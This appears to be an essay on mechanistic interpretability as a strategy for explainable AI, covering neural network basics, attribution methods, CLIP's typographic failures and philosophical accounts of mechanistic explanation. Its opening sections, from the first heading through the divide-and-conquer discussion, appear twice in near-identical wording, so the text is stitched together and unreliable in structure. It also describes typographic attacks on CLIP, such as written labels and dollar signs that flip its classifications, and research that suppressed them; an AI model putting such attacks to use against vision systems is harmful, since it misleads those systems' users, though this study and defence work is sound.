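# Mechanistic explanation as a strategy for explainable AI

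## Why are mechanistic explanations of AI systems wanted?

Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to make the behaviour of opaque AI systems understandable to people. It can offer mechanistic explanations, which describe how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation together produce some behaviour. Philosophers of science developed the idea for biology and neuroscience. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for such explanations of artificial neural networks, mostly under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

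Neural networks now support or take over human tasks, from recommending music to making medical decisions, and they sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that the usual methods of explainable AI leave such failures unexplained because they never show how the system works as a whole.

### What a neural network computes

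A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output a probability for each of a thousand labels. The basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero, so that a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

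a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. It changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input.

Engineers choose the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the connections and the function each neuron computes, but they do not choose the weights. Training sets the weights without anyone writing down how to do the task. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this process many times.

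Convolutional networks, a classic design for processing images, apply small grids of weights called filters to a picture. Each filter covers a patch a few pixels wide. The network multiplies the patch's pixel values by the filter's weights, sums the products, and repeats this across the picture to produce a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes the remaining stages. The network sets negative values to zero, and pooling layers shrink the maps by merging neighbouring values. Further filters then work on these maps, combining edges and lines into curves, and curves into more complex shapes. The last layers use the results to compute one score per class, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

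The transformer, the design behind current language models, begins by cutting its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and square patches in an image. Each token has its own vector (a list of numbers), and this vector works as a running sum: every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the sum the residual stream. A layer makes two additions. The first comes from its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A head computes, for each token, how much weight to place on each of the tokens available to it, and then adds a weighted average of information drawn from them. The second addition comes from a small ordinary network (an MLP) that handles each token separately. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, write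 the whole step as

lᵢ = lᵢ₋₁ + Attn(lᵢ₋₁) + MLP(lᵢ₋₁ + Attn(lᵢ₋₁)),

where lᵢ is the running sum after layer i. Since the contributions of the heads simply add up, an experimenter can delete the term that belongs to one head and let the rest of the calculation run.

### Opacity and the usual remedies

A network can be opaque even though anyone who has the file can print every weight and every activation on a given input. Kästner and Crook, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, define opacity as a lack of knowledge of a system's epistemically relevant elements. These elements are any robust patterns that underlie or maintain the system's behaviour and matter for what a given person wants to know. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, a purpose and a time. A network may be opaque to a doctor who uses it and less so to the engineer who debugs it, and it may become less opaque to both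 even if its weights stay the same.

A network's weights are visible, but the relevant patterns are not marked in them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, repeat a comparison by Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, between studying a network and reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The compiled program contains every instruction, but not the names and comments that would have explained what each part is for. Individual neurons are a poor guide to this missing information. Rabiza points out that a neuron does simple arithmetic, but that examining it in isolation does not show what it contributes to the network's behaviour. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, link it to the hypothesis that a network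 can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting the concepts' representations overlap.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) sampled 50 neurons from a late layer of CLIP, an image model by OpenAI. They judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 6% not interpretable so far. One neuron in the model responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and came from one layer, and they depend on the researchers' own judgment.

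Most XAI methods examine the relation between a network's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. A hypothetical loan decision illustrates what they provide. A bank's network uses an applicant's details to estimate the probability of repayment, and the bank lends if the probability is at least 0.50. One applicant has debts of 12,000, eight months in her present job and a fairly good income. Her score is 0.38, so the bank turns her down.

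Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the result. If the average applicant scores 0.60, an attribution might assign −0.18 to debt, −0.09 to short time in the job and +0.05 to income, which together account for the drop to 0.38. Some methods, such as integrated gradients, use the rate at which the output changes with each input. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the attribution is shown as a heatmap, or saliency map, over the image.

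LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) estimates how much each input matters by building a second model. A program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula, called the local surrogate, to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For our applicant, the formula might show the score falling by 0.02 with each additional 1,000 of debt. It holds only for applications similar to hers; for someone with ten times her income, the slope may be quite different. Kästner and Crook note that LIME has helped people assess the quality of rival classifiers.

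A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision. For example, a bank would have approved an applicant's loan if she had owed 6,000 instead of 12,000. One can check this by running the bank's neural network on the altered application. This explanation is probably the most useful one for the applicant, because it shows her what to do.

All of these statements may be true together, and still nobody knows whether some neurons in the network compute the ratio of debt to income, or respond to some other combination of details that happened to accompany default in the training data. The difference would show up with an applicant unlike those the bank has seen before, say one whose pay arrives twice a year. (Whether attributions are reliable even on their own terms is a separate worry.)

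### The divide-and-conquer charge

Kästner and Crook call the prevailing practice a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop various methods, identify the contexts where people need explanations, and match methods to contexts. Kästner and Crook grant that this has been productive and that some questions need nothing more. They object that each method picks up only one kind of information, much as EEG measures electrical potentials and cannot reveal the structure of a brain, and that the results of separate methods remain unconnected. A "global" method in the sense of the XAI literature, one that describes a whole model rather than a single decision, would not solve this problem. A partial dependence plot, for example, could show how the bank's scores vary with debt across all applicants, but not what happens between the input and the score. Kästner and Crook instead want a "holistic"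 account of the trained network's functional organisation, meaning which components there are, what each does, and how they work together.

One argument for needing mechanistic explanations is legal. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the human overseers of high-risk systems be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and watch for unexpected performance. This requirement alone seems to me too weak to show that mechanistic explanations are needed, since good testing also reveals capacities and limitations.

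## Why are mechanistic explanations of AI systems wanted?

Explainable AI (XAI) research aims to make the behaviour of opaque AI systems understandable to people. Some of this research offers mechanistic explanations, which describe how a system's parts, their activities and their organisation together produce some behaviour. Philosophers of science developed the idea for biology and neuroscience. Since about 2020, researchers have looked for such explanations for artificial neural networks, mostly under the name "mechanistic interpretability".

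Neural networks now assist with or take over human tasks, from recommending music to making medical decisions, and they sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that the usual explainable AI (XAI) methods cannot guard against such failures because they do not show how the system works as a whole.

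### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output a probability for each of a thousand labels. The basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero, so that a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

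a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. It changes with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input.

Engineers choose the number of layers in a network, the number of neurons in each layer, the connections and the function inside each neuron. Training sets the weights, without anyone writing down how to do the task. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and changes the weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps a great many times.

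Convolutional networks, a classic design for images, apply small grids of weights called filters to the picture. The network multiplies the pixel values in a small patch by a filter's weights, sums them, records the result, then moves the filter along and repeats. This produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes the remaining stages. The network sets negative values to zero, and pooling layers shrink the maps by merging neighbouring values. Further filters then work on the maps instead of the pixels, combining edges, lines and curves into more complex shapes. The last layers produce one score per class, and the softmax function rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

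The transformer, the design behind current language models, begins by cutting its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a text and square patches in an image. Each token has its own vector (a list of numbers), and this vector works as a running sum: every layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the sum the residual stream. A layer makes two additions. The first comes from its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. A head computes, for each token, how much weight to place on each of the tokens available to it, and then adds a weighted average of information drawn from them. The second addition comes from a small ordinary network (an MLP) that handles each token separately. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, write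 the whole step in roughly this form:

lᵢ = lᵢ₋₁ + Attn(lᵢ₋₁) + MLP(lᵢ₋₁ + Attn(lᵢ₋₁)),

where lᵢ is the running sum after layer i. Since the contributions of the heads simply add up, an experimenter can delete the term that belongs to one head and let the rest of the calculation run.

### Opacity and the usual remedies

Anyone who has a network's file can print every weight and every activation on a given input, but the network can still be opaque. Kästner and Crook, following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, define opacity as a lack of knowledge of a system's epistemically relevant elements. These are robust patterns that underlie or maintain the system's behaviour and matter for what a given person wants to know. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, a purpose and a time. A network may be more opaque to a doctor who uses it than to the engineer who debugs it, and it may become less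 opaque to both without any change to its weights.

A network's weights are visible, but nothing in them marks the relevant patterns. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, repeat a comparison by Chris Olah, a founder of the field, between studying a network and reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The compiled program contains every instruction, but not the names and comments that would explain what each part is for. Rabiza points out that a neuron does simple arithmetic, but studying it in isolation does not show what it contributes to the network's behaviour. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that this happens because a network can encode more concepts than it has neurons by letting their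 representations overlap.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) sampled 50 neurons from a late layer of CLIP, an image model by OpenAI. They judged 76% of them interpretable, 18% polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 6% not interpretable so far. They also found a neuron that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The percentages are rough because they come from a small sample of one layer, and they relied on the researchers' own judgment.

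Most familiar XAI methods examine the relation between a network's inputs and outputs without examining its components. An invented loan application illustrates what these methods provide. A bank's network takes an applicant's details and outputs a probability of repayment, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. One applicant has debts of 12,000, eight months in her present job and a fairly good income. Her score is 0.38, so the bank turns her down.

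Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the result. If the average applicant scores 0.60 and a particular applicant scores 0.38, an attribution might assign −0.18 to debt, −0.09 to short time in the job, and +0.05 to income, which add up to the difference. Some methods, such as integrated gradients, use the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. For an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the attribution is a heatmap, or saliency map, over the image.

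LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) estimates the importance of inputs using a second model. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the network's score for each, and fits a simple linear formula, called the local surrogate, to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. For the rejected applicant, the formula might show the score falling by 0.02 with each additional 1,000 of debt. It holds only for applications similar to hers, and the slope may be quite different for someone with ten times her income. Kästner and Crook note that LIME has helped people assess the quality of competing classifiers.

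A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the decision. For example, the bank would have given the applicant a loan if she had owed 6,000 instead of 12,000. We can check this by running the network on the altered application. This kind of explanation is probably the most useful one for the applicant, because she can learn from it what to do.

All of these statements may be true together, and still nobody knows whether some neurons in the network compute the ratio of debt to income, or respond to some other combination of details that happened to accompany default in the training data. The difference would show up with an applicant unlike those in the bank's records, say one whose pay arrives twice a year. (Whether attributions are reliable even on their own terms is a separate worry.)

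### The divide-and-conquer charge

Kästner and Crook call the prevailing practice in explainable AI a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop methods, identify the contexts in which people need explanations, and match methods to contexts. Kästner and Crook grant that this has been productive and is enough for some questions. But they object that each method picks up only one kind of information, much as EEG measures electrical potentials and cannot reveal the structure of a brain, and that the results of separate methods are not connected.

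Methods that the XAI literature calls "global", because they describe a whole model rather than a single decision, don't fill the gap either. A partial dependence plot could show how the bank's scores vary with debt across all applicants, but not what happens between the input and the score. Kästner and Crook instead want a "holistic" account of the trained network's functional organisation, covering which components there are, what each does, and how they work together.

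One reason given for wanting mechanistic explanations is legal. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the human overseers of a high-risk system can "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of it and watch for unexpected performance. This requirement alone doesn't establish the need for mechanistic explanations, since good testing also reveals capacities and limitations. The stronger reason is that no test can cover all the inputs a network may receive. Someone who knows how the parts work together can anticipate behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried, and CLIP is the example given.

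OpenAI trained CLIP to predict which text accompanied a given image on the internet. To classify an image, a user gives CLIP several candidate descriptions and takes the best match. Kästner and Crook write that sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple is enough to make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. (The label in OpenAI's own photograph reads "iPod", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.) Ordinary reliability tests had not made this error foreseeable. A saliency map would correctly highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP goes by the written word rather than the visible fruit.

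The explanation comes from neurons that Goh and colleagues found in convolutional versions of CLIP's vision network. Some of these neurons respond to a subject whether it is photographed, drawn or written. One responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings of the character and the written word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. Later stages of the network receive the same signal in each case, so a written word counts as evidence for the thing it names. If that is right, adding dollar signs to a photograph should push the classification towards "piggy bank". Goh and colleagues tried such attacks on 1,000 images, altering 7 to 8% of the pixels. Dollar signs succeeded on 36.4% of the images, and the word "trash" caused 95.4% to be classified as waste containers. Studying the neurons helped predict which text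 should work, but evidently not how often.

Kästner and Crook describe a fault that researchers found and then explained. Goh and colleagues instead present the attack as the test of a hypothesis that the neurons had suggested, which would make it a prediction and a stronger argument for looking inside the model. But their list of contributions credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read and with proposing the attacks on that basis. The team also found several effective words, including "pizza" and "rifle", by a brute-force search through class names that required no knowledge of neurons. Anyone who suspects the weakness can confirm it with a pen and a sheet of paper. The inner structure therefore provided an explanation and a good guide to where to test. That is still valuable when the concern is "hidden vulnerabilities that are not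 apparent from testing", as Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said of this research in Fortune (2021).

Later work used the explanation to correct the error. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied versions of CLIP that process images with a transformer. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, to identify the written word at each layer. The probes did poorly in the early layers, but their accuracy rose steeply in the second half of the network and passed 99% by the last layer. The rise followed a handful of attention heads that place unusually high weight on the image patches containing text. Setting the contribution of selected heads to zero, at most about a tenth of all heads, improved accuracy on mislabelled images by up to 22% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images from the same collection by less than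 1%. Liu and colleagues located similar heads without class labels and shifted their attention away from the image patches. They report gains of up to 46.9%, with accuracy on ordinary images again falling by about 1% or less. These results go further than the earlier findings about neurons because the experimenters changed the suspected parts directly and the error largely went away.

Kästner and Crook thought it lucky that nobody used CLIP in high-stakes settings, and asked readers to imagine a similar system scanning for weapons at an airport. But Hufe and colleagues list healthcare and content moderation among the fields that have now adopted CLIP models, and they show that written text can mislead a medical model that diagnoses skin lesions.

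### What "mechanistic" means

The term "mechanistic interpretability" is newer than many of the methods it covers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it to Olah, who coined it for the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. A circuit is a group of connected components that carries out a particular behaviour. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated work on image models and had begun to attract serious doubts. In 2021, a group at Anthropic that included members of the Circuits team gave the first explicit definition, describing the work as an attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of transformers, as a programmer might turn a binary file back into readable source code.

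The word "mechanistic" has since come to be used more widely and less precisely. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the network's intermediate representations. This excludes studies that test only inputs and outputs, and studies that only correlate activations with features of the input. The broad technical sense includes any study of a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural. In one, "mechanistic" refers to work by members of a particular community, which grew up largely on internet forums among people worried about the dangers of AI. In the other, it refers to interpretability research in general.

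The cultural senses of "mechanistic" grew out of a divide between two research communities. Researchers in natural language processing had been analysing the internals of language models since about 2016. When the Circuits researchers moved from images to language in 2021, they and the newcomers who followed them often took up the same questions without engaging with that literature, which drew complaints that they were reinventing methods. Soon a paper's technique no longer determined whether it was called mechanistic. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, counted activation patching (copying a component's activation from one input into the run on another) as mechanistic, but not the paper to which he credited the technique. By 2024 many of the natural language processing researchers were also calling their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest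 that this was partly because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

Some authors have tried to tighten the term again. One proposal, which Saphra and Wiegreffe report without adopting, requires a complete causal pathway from input to output, which would disqualify some of the field's best-known results. Induction heads, for instance, are attention heads that help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed the earlier "A". An account of them does not explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out. The explanation must concern the network itself and not the surrounding system, refer to real entities within it, trace a continuous causal chain instead of a statistical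 correlation, and yield predictions that could turn out false.

Kästner and Crook base their definition less on the methods themselves than on their coordinated use in a continuing investigation. They therefore count representation engineering as mechanistic, although its inventors presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. The choice of definition affects what researchers can claim from a result. A probe can recover the written word from CLIP's late layers, but this finding is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense, because the network might not use what the probe detects. The finding from removing the attention heads is mechanistic in the narrow sense as well, and the control over a system that Kästner and Crook promise depends on findings that meet this narrow definition.

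## What is a mechanistic explanation in the philosophy of science?

The demand for real entities and a continuous causal chain comes from a dispute among philosophers of science about what an explanation is. In the mid-twentieth century, the dominant view was that scientists explain an event by deriving it from laws of nature. The "new mechanists", who include William Bechtel, Carl Craver, Lindley Darden, Stuart Glennan and Peter Machamer, objected that biologists seldom do this. Biologists usually explain a phenomenon by showing how it is produced.

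### Explanation as derivation from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) gave the older view its standard form, the deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "relating to laws"). On this model, an explanation is an argument. Its conclusion, the explanandum, is a sentence describing the phenomenon. Its premises, the explanans, state particular conditions and general laws. The premises must be true and testable, the conclusion must follow logically from them, and the derivation must depend on at least one law.

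Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then rises fast. Heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass and rises. The conditions here are the partly filled glass tube and its sudden immersion, and the laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. One can deduce the drop and the rise from these conditions and laws.

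Someone who knew the same premises before the immersion could have predicted how the mercury would move. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event has happened. By this standard, "the car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" is an incomplete explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from that information alone.

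The model faced a series of counterexamples, which Salmon collects in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. The best known is Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole. Suppose the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is 30° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow is 10 / tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres long. This derivation seems to explain the shadow's length. But someone who has measured the shadow can reverse the calculation to derive the pole's height. The reversed argument uses the same law and true premises, so it also meets all the model's requirements. Yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 17.3 metres long.

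The barometer case shows that we can predict an event without explaining it. Suppose it is a law that a storm follows whenever a working barometer drops sharply. We can then derive the storm from the reading, and a sailor would be wise to rely on it. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both, and jamming the needle wouldn't prevent the storm. Salmon adds that long before Newton, mariners knew how the tides varied with the position and phase of the moon. They could have built flawless deductive-nomological arguments from that regularity, but they couldn't explain the tides until Newton supplied the causal connection.

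Irrelevant premises cause another problem. Men who regularly take birth control pills don't get pregnant, and from this generalisation we can derive that a particular man who takes them will not, even though the pills have nothing to do with it.

Some philosophers wanted to keep the derivation and add a further condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher did roughly this in their theories of explanation as unification. Others thought causation was missing. Wesley Salmon first tried to capture it with probabilities, counting a factor as relevant if it changes the probability of the outcome. This rules out the pills as an explanation, because they don't change a man's chance of pregnancy. But a common cause with two effects can produce the same pattern of probabilities as a chain in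 which one event causes the next, so probabilities alone don't show what causes what. By 1984, Salmon had abandoned this approach and held that an explanation traces the causal processes and interactions behind an event.

Biology gave further reasons to doubt that laws explain phenomena. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), discuss cellular respiration, the process by which cells store energy from food in molecules of ATP. In its last phase, the ratio of oxygen consumed to ATP produced does not exceed 1:3. Even if we call this regularity a law, they argue, it only describes what needs explaining. The explanation is that the main ATP-forming process occurs three times in a sequence of reactions that ends with water. Bechtel and Abrahamsen also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 that contained both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none that contained both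 "law" and "protein synthesis". The respiration example is the better argument, because titles show only which words biologists prefer.

### Three definitions of a mechanism

Glennan probably gave the first definition of the new kind in 1996. He defined the mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through parts interacting "according to direct causal laws". He thus kept laws, but applied them to how parts within the system affect one another. In 2002 he replaced them with "invariant, change-relating generalizations", which describe how a change in one part alters another and, unlike laws of physics, need not hold universally.

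*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) drops laws from its account of explanation. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) ranks it among the most cited papers in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. Machamer, Darden and Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one. Their definition gives activities, such as binding and diffusing, the same standing as the entities that bind and diffuse.

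Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and how these are organised. They chose the word "operation" to draw attention to the parts involved. An enzyme, for example, operates on another molecule and changes it. They were also wary of definitions that give a mechanism a start and a finish, because a mechanism inside a larger one responds continuously to what happens around it.

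These definitions don't cover the same cases. The greenhouse effect traps the sun's heat in the atmosphere but serves no purpose, so it fits poorly with a definition that mentions a function. A chain of events that happens only once doesn't fit a definition that requires regular changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which Craver co-wrote, reports that many philosophers have therefore settled on a minimal definition: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon.

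Critics including John Dupré and Daniel Weiskopf object that such a minimal definition is trivial. In reply, the entry lists things that are not mechanisms, including correlations, mere sequences (Wednesday follows Tuesday), mathematical proofs and the periodic table. A finished jigsaw puzzle is not a mechanism either, because its parts have a definite arrangement but do nothing. The definition therefore excludes some things, but how much it excludes inside a complicated system depends on what "responsible for" means, which it leaves open.

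### The elements

Bechtel and Abrahamsen illustrate their definition with the heart. Every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, in this case the pumping of blood, and the choice of phenomenon determines the mechanism's boundaries. If a doctor wants to explain the sound of a heartbeat instead, the closing of the valves becomes central, and much of what matters for pumping becomes irrelevant. How scientists decide which parts count is the question of constitutive relevance, which needs separate treatment.

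The heart's entities, or parts, include four chambers and four valves. Glennan at first required that one could in principle remove a part and study its properties elsewhere. Heart valves meet this requirement, but it may be too strict for the short-lived molecules in some biochemical reactions. The heart's activities include the contraction and relaxation of the chambers, in which the chambers are active and the blood is passive, since it only changes place. The valves stop the blood from flowing backwards.

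A mechanism differs from a sum of parts because what it does depends on how its parts are organised. The heart's weight is the total weight of its parts however they are arranged, but its pumping depends on where the valves sit and when the chambers contract. If the same chambers contracted at the wrong moments, they would move little blood.

Start and end conditions are easiest to see in Machamer, Darden and Craver's examples. DNA replication starts with a double helix. The helix unwinds and exposes its bases, complementary bases bond to them, and after several more stages there are two helices. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worried about cases like the heart, which has no such natural endpoint. They pay more attention to external circumstances. Yeast cells, for example, ferment only when glucose and ADP (the molecule that cells convert into ATP) are available and oxygen is not.

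The parts of a mechanism can also be mechanisms themselves. The heart is part of the circulatory system, and its walls consist of muscle cells that contract by a mechanism of their own. A working part of a mechanism is at a lower mechanistic level than the whole. Levels in this sense are local, so we can't compare the level of a heart valve with that of a gear in a clock. They don't depend on size, although a part can't be larger than the whole. As Rabiza notes, explanations "bottom out" at components that a field regards as unproblematic. A cardiologist, for example, doesn't need to explain the heart in terms of particle physics.

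According to the entry on mechanisms, a mechanism can also involve chance, contain feedback loops, and have components scattered across a system. Bechtel and Robert Richardson recommended looking for localised components as a research strategy, but recognised that scientists sometimes have to give it up.

### What brought it about and what it consists in

Salmon distinguished two kinds of causal explanation. An etiological explanation gives the causal history of a phenomenon, for example that a balloon expanded because someone heated it. A constitutive explanation describes the mechanism underlying the phenomenon, which in this case is that the air molecules move faster as the air warms and push harder on the rubber. Salmon concentrated on etiological explanations, and the new mechanists took up constitutive ones.

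An etiological explanation can be good without describing a mechanism. Smoking explains a case of lung cancer even if the speaker knows nothing about how smoke damages cells. For CLIP's mistake about the labelled apple, an etiological explanation would mention its training on captioned images. A constitutive explanation would describe the attention heads that pick up written words and what later layers do with the result. Mechanistic interpretability mostly seeks constitutive explanations.

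### The action potential

An action potential is the brief electrical pulse that a nerve cell sends along its axon, the long fibre leading away from the cell body. At rest, the inside of the fibre is about 65 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Sodium ions are more concentrated outside the fibre, and potassium ions are more concentrated inside. When a stimulus makes the inside sufficiently less negative, sodium channels, which are proteins that form pores in the membrane, begin to open. Positively charged sodium ions flow in and make the inside even less negative, which opens more sodium channels. Within about a millisecond, the voltage reaches about +40 millivolts. The sodium channels then shut off while slower potassium channels open, potassium flows out, and the voltage falls, dipping briefly below its resting value. Meanwhile, current has spread to the next stretch of membrane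 and started the same cycle there.

The phenomenon is a pulse with a characteristic shape and speed. The entities are the membrane, the ions and the two types of channel. Much of the organisation is timing. If potassium channels opened as quickly as sodium channels, the outward current would cancel much of the inward current and the pulse might never form. Each channel is itself a mechanism, and the pulse is a component in a larger one, since it triggers the release of chemical signals to the next cell when it reaches the end of the axon.

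Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the pulse mathematically in 1952, before anyone had identified a channel. They worked on the giant axon of the squid, which is thick enough to take a wire inside. Using a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage, they measured the current that flowed at each setting. Replacing most of the sodium in the surrounding fluid let them separate the sodium current from the potassium current. They then summarised the results in an equation for the total current I across the membrane:

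I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − EK) + gNa·m³·h·(V − ENa) + gL·(V − EL)

V is the voltage. The first term covers the charge the membrane stores, as a capacitor does, and the others cover the flow of potassium, sodium, and a small leak. Each flow is the product of a conductance (how easily the ions get through) and a driving force, the difference between V and the voltage at which that flow would stop. The constants gK and gNa are the maximum conductances for potassium and sodium. The quantities n, m and h range from 0 to 1 and determine what fraction of the maximum conductance is available at any moment. Each follows an equation of the form dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β depend on V.

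Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted these rules to membranes held at fixed voltages. When they let the voltage vary freely, the equations produced a realistic action potential. Its calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the actual axon. If deriving a phenomenon from true generalisations were enough to explain it, Hodgkin and Huxley would have explained the action potential.

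Craver, in *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006) and later writings, argued that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations described how the membrane's conductances changed without yet explaining it. He accepted that parts of the equations described real features of the membrane, such as its stored charge and the forces on the ions, but he objected to the variables n, m and h. Hodgkin and Huxley had suggested that potassium might cross only where four particles in the membrane were all in the right position, which would account for the fourth power of n. But they chose the exponent to fit the curves, and remarked that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but wasn't worth the complication. They also warned that the success of the equations was no evidence for the mechanism they had in mind, and that equations of a very different form could have described the data as well.

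Later research filled the gap. Tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison, was found to block the sodium current but not the potassium current, which suggested that the two ions cross the membrane by separate pathways. From 1976, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann's patch clamp allowed experimenters to record the current through a single channel. Each channel jumps between closed and open, although the current across the whole membrane changes smoothly. Molecular biologists then worked out the structure of the channel proteins and found charged segments that move when the voltage changes. The typical voltage-gated potassium channel has four subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, much as n⁴ suggests. The sodium channel fits m³h less well, because its shutting off is partly tied to its opening, whereas the equation treats the two as independent. Knowledge of the channels also gave researchers new ways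 to intervene and let them explain why a certain poison or mutation disturbs the pulse.

Craver's critics argue that the 1952 model was already explanatory without these later details. Marcel Weber held that Hodgkin and Huxley explained the action potential by applying laws of physics and electrochemistry to the membrane. Craver replied that those laws determine what current flows through a given conductance, but don't explain why the conductance changes. Arnon Levy's objection in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2014) is harder to dismiss. He reads the model as deliberately abstract. On his reading, it explains the behaviour of the whole cell as the combined result of many small events in the membrane, and the molecular details of those events don't matter for this purpose.

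Whether Hodgkin and Huxley's equations are explanatory depends largely on the phenomenon to be explained. If we take the voltage-dependence of the conductances as given, the equations explain the shape of the pulse and why a stimulus below a certain strength doesn't trigger it. Hodgkin and Huxley acknowledged that the equations don't explain the voltage-dependence itself.

### Sketches, possibilities and mapping

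Mechanists distinguish two ways in which an explanation like this may be incomplete. A mechanism sketch describes some of the parts and activities but has gaps that nobody can yet fill. The entry on mechanisms notes that vague verbs such as "activate" or "inhibit" often mark these gaps. A mechanism schema also lacks detail, but someone can supply it when needed. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema, because a biologist can put in a particular gene and describe the steps that the arrows stand for. The entry acknowledges that the contrast is too sharp, since completeness comes in degrees.

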